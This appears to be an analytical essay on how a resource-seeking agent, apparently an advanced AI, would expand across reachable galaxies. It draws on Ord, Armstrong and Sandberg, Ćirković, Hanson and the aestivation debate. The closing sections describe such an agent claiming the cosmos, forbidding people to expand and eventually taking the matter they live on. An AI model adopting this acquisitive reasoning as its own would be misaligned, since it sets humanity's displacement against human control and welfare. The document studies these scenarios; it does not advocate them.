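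In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) defines the affectable universe as the region that our actions could ever influence, and puts its present radius at 16.5 billion light years. It contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can observe. According to *The Expanding Universe* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already outside the affectable universe.

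Each year of delay now shortens the reachable radius, about 16.5 billion light years, by one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion per year. The region holds about 20 billion galaxies, so three or four slip out of reach every year, which is an enormous loss in absolute terms but a tiny share of what remains. If an agent postponed its expansion by a year to spare people's habitat, it would give up less than a billionth of the galaxies it could eventually reach, which supports Redwood Research's view that such restraint would sacrifice little.

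Ord estimates that the expansion of space will take about 150 billion years to put every group of galaxies out of reach of every other. Anyone in our Local Group will then be limited to its 55 galaxies. All these figures assume that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, but Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model.

### The price of a galaxy

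Reaching other galaxies may take surprisingly few physical resources. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe a project that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where it becomes more solar collectors, which power more mining. If each batch takes five years to process, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The collectors then form a swarm around the Sun.

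The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a machine that can copy itself and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the copying machine weighs 30 grams, since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. They also consider a 500-tonne machine based on a cautious design from 1980.

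| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies targeted | Launch time with 30-gram machines | With 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times apply if the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and uses it only for launches. They cover launching two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where hitting a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. If large dust grains were ten times as common, probes would have trouble getting beyond the Local Group.

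In the fusion case, sending machines to each galaxy takes as much energy as the Sun puts out in 28 millionths of a second, or in eight minutes if the machines are heavy. Even if this estimate were wrong by many orders of magnitude, the trip would be worthwhile for a patient enough agent that could use another galaxy. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 3 million years away at 80 per cent of light speed, so even with this ratio of yield to energy used, the trip is worthwhile only if the agent discounts the future by less than about 0.002 per cent a year.

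Impatience is a much weaker restraint on expansion to nearby stars. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a star's future output is worth about 100 years of output on the day a probe arrives. If the probe costs the same as before, it is worth sending to any star within about 2,600 light years, a range that includes tens of millions of stars. Sandberg and colleagues also doubt that advanced civilisations would discount much, because such civilisations would face fewer dangers and could switch themselves off during the wait and experience it as an instant.

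### Compact societies and a burning frontier

Even if probes take few resources to build and launch, an agent may not want to send them. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts two models of an advanced civilisation. The "empire-state" spreads from star to star, while the "city-state" stays around one or a few stars and focuses on using its resources more efficiently. Ćirković argues that the city-state is much more likely.

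One argument against expansion is that people expand for biological reasons, such as having children and filling every habitat, and these reasons would largely disappear in a civilisation of machines. Another is that a widely spread civilisation computes less efficiently because messages take so long to travel between its parts. A compact "city-state" civilisation could also last a very long time on local resources. Stars turn less than 1 per cent of their mass into usable energy, while the gravity of a dead star can provide at least ten times as much. Ćirković adds that conquest takes a lot of resources, that those who control large military forces are tempted into tyranny, and that astronomers have found no galactic empires.

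The claim that compact societies also last longer has weaker support. Ćirković credits the long survival of China and the Catholic Church to their understanding of limits, and says that ignoring limits contributed to the fall of every historical empire. But he calls such historical arguments the weakest in his paper.

The argument from biology doesn't apply to an agent that expands to get resources for some other goal. Greater efficiency doesn't remove such an agent's reason to expand, because if a dead star yields ten times as much energy as a burning one, two dead stars yield twenty times as much. The city-state model does fit agents whose goals saturate or require all their parts to stay in close contact. Ćirković also expected interstellar expansion to continue to require a lot of resources, but Armstrong and Sandberg's later estimate contradicts this.

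Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by asking which colonists would end up at the frontier, regardless of what the typical colonist wanted. In the model, colonies grow at a star and then launch "seeds" towards other stars. Colonists have varied goals, nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, and the process runs for many generations.

Suppose a colony that waits long enough can launch 1,000 seeds, of which 100 survive. Another colony could launch as soon as it had 10 seeds, expect one to survive, and reach the next star earlier. Its descendants would then move ahead, and the colonies at the frontier would be those that behaved the same way. Lineages would keep getting faster until they could not go any faster without dying out. At that point, on average, one seed launched from each star survives to found a new colony. Colonies at the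 frontier then use almost everything they gain from their stars to compete, as in Tullock's contests with many contestants.

These colonists take only what supports fast growth and leave anything slow to exploit, which may include most starlight and most of the stars' mass. Hanson allows that slower waves of colonists might follow and use what was left. The model also implies that, if the risk to seeds is constant over distance, colonists should wait to launch in earnest until growth at home begins to slow, because until then they gain more by building up their industry than by leaving sooner.

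Ćirković and Hanson disagree mostly about who decides. Ćirković treats a civilisation as able to choose a path and keep to it, while Hanson assumes that colonies choose separately and that selection determines which choices prevail. Hanson (2008) later stated explicitly that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

Armstrong and Sandberg weaken Hanson's assumption of many generations. If a civilisation launches probes from its home star directly at every galaxy, two or three steps are enough to reach every star, so selection has few generations in which to act. *Space races* makes the same contrast between short hops and long flights, but warns that competition inside a civilisation could still change its strategy. An agent that launched faithful copies of itself would therefore probably not use up its resources racing its own colonies,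 though it might still race others.

Armstrong and Sandberg also object to explanations that require everyone to stay at home, because a single group that wanted to expand could do so with few resources. A government that opposed expansion might send "police probes" across the universe to stop such a group or to keep alien civilisations from getting there first. The government would then have claimed those galaxies even though it didn't want to use them.

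### Would computation be cheaper in a colder universe?

Sandberg and colleagues argue that an agent that had claimed its galaxies should wait a very long time before using them. They call this *aestivation*, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and offer it as a possible reason why we see no aliens.

The argument for waiting starts from the Landauer limit, which is lower in colder surroundings and still applies when reversible computers correct their errors. The coldest heat sink available everywhere is the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, now at about 3 kelvin. It cools as space expands. Distances between galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Each doubling will halve the temperature, so a joule will be enough for twice as many bit erasures.

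Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the cooling stops after about 1.4 trillion years, at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the cosmic horizon itself emits faint radiation. Dividing 3 kelvin by this temperature gives the multiplier of about 10³⁰. At that temperature, the mass of the Earth, converted entirely into energy, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

No useful computer could run at the final temperature, close to 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because even one the size of a supercluster would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure to get rid of the heat. The paper treats 10⁻⁸ kelvin as more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects limit the computer more than heat does. The background will be that cold in about 270 billion years. A joule would then be enough for 300 million times as many erasures as it is now, which is far less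 than 10³⁰ times but still a large gain from waiting.

Waiting would not make computation unlimited. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that life could stretch a finite energy supply by hibernating, but *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* replied that eternal material life is implausible in any universe. Sandberg and colleagues accept that an agent with finite resources can perform only a finite number of erasures. The existence of a lowest temperature helps their argument, because without one an agent might always do better by postponing its computation further.

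### Moving disorder somewhere else

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the inference that agents should wait because erasing a bit will take less energy later. They argue that erasing one bit uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the outside temperature. The temperature of the sky matters only if the agent gets rid of its disorder by releasing heat into it. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from its most disordered state and could absorb the disorder instead.

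An ideal engine running between two insulated blocks of equal heat capacity, one at 300 kelvin and the other at 100, can power bit erasures and put the resulting entropy into the blocks until both reach 200 kelvin. If each block takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, roughly as much as a kilogram of rock at room temperature, their total entropy rises by 1,000 × ln(4/3), or 288 joules per kelvin. That corresponds to 3.0 × 10²⁵ erased bits. The number is the same in any era because the process doesn't involve the background radiation.

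The situation changes when the agent has only one uniformly warm object left and uses the sky as its cold side. Let the object have heat capacity *C* and temperature *T_R*, and let the sky be at temperature *T*. As the object cools, an ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − *T*/*T_R* of each bit of heat into work. Adding this up until the object is as cold as the sky, and dividing by the *kT* ln 2 that each erasure takes, gives the number of erasures:

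*N* = (*C*/(*k* ln 2)) × (*T_R*/*T* − 1 − ln(*T_R*/*T*)).

For an object at 300 kelvin and the present sky at 3 kelvin, *T_R*/*T* is 100 and the second bracket is 100 − 1 − 4.6 = 94.4. If the agent waits about 40 billion years until the sky cools to 0.3 kelvin, the ratio is 1,000 and the bracket is 1,000 − 1 − 6.9 = 992.1. The next table again uses a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin.

| Strategy | Second bracket | Erasures |
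|---|---|---|
| Use the object now, then exploit each small drop in the sky's temperature immediately | 94.4 | 9.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Use the object now, then wait for 0.3 K and use it again | 94.4 + 6.7 | 1.06 × 10²⁸ |
| Wait for 0.3 K before using it at all | 992.1 | 1.04 × 10²⁹ |

Waiting therefore yields 10.5 times as many erasures as using the object now. Bennett and colleagues accept this result and agree that an agent in this position should wait. But they argue that an agent would be in this position only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought that matter to a uniform temperature.

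For example, if the agent leaves the two blocks alone until the sky has cooled to 0.3 kelvin, it can use them for a total of 1.38 × 10²⁹ erasures. If it first uses the difference between them for 3.0 × 10²⁵ erasures, it will have exactly that many fewer left for later, so it gains nothing by waiting. It gives up many later erasures for each early one only if it releases heat into the present sky.

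Even so, nearly all of this agent's possible erasures depend on the cold sky of the far future. The reply shows that an agent has no reason to be idle now, but it doesn't show that the agent should use up everything early. Bennett and colleagues also warn that a more realistic model might remove the advantage of waiting, since insulation is never perfect and the radiation thins out as it cools.

### Claiming and spending

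Sandberg and colleagues' agent saves most of its resources for later, and Bennett and colleagues' agent starts using them now, but neither has a reason to leave resources unclaimed.

In the aestivation argument, the agent expands first and then waits for the universe to cool before computing. Delaying the launch by a year reduces its reach by one part in 5.5 billion, while a year of cooling increases the computing it can do per joule by only about one part in 14 billion. By launching now and computing later, it avoids the loss and still gets the gain. It also has to guard its territory while it is dormant. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving automatic systems to stop newcomers from wasting the resources, for example by banning self-replicating probes.

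An agent like this might leave people alone for a long time. Over its lifetime, a typical star loses only about 0.07 per cent of its mass by shining, so an agent that could turn any matter into energy would lose little by letting the Sun burn. An agent that could get energy only from fusion would have a reason to intervene immediately, because the Sun would be burning fuel the agent could use. Even an agent that let the Sun burn would forbid people to expand, and would eventually want the matter they live on.

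The reply by Bennett and colleagues adds a reason to acquire more matter. An agent that has run out of temperature differences in its own matter can still build an insulated box around some of the background radiation and use the trapped radiation as a cold reservoir. Because the radiation can't escape, the agent can reverse the process later and still get the full benefit of a colder sky. Even cold matter with no usable energy is therefore worth having, because it can form the box's walls.

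The boxes would have to be huge, because radiation at 3 kelvin holds so little entropy. To absorb the entropy from the table's 9.9 × 10²⁷ erasures while warming only to 3.8 kelvin, a box would have to be about 1,500 kilometres on each side. A box that size would serve a single object of about one kilogram, so an agent with a planet's worth of warm matter could use a great deal of material for walls.

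An agent with a saturating goal might not need to expand. Sandberg and colleagues mention civilisations that could stay at home and meet all their needs by waiting for the universe to cool. But they consider this risky, because an expanding civilisation might arrive during the wait.
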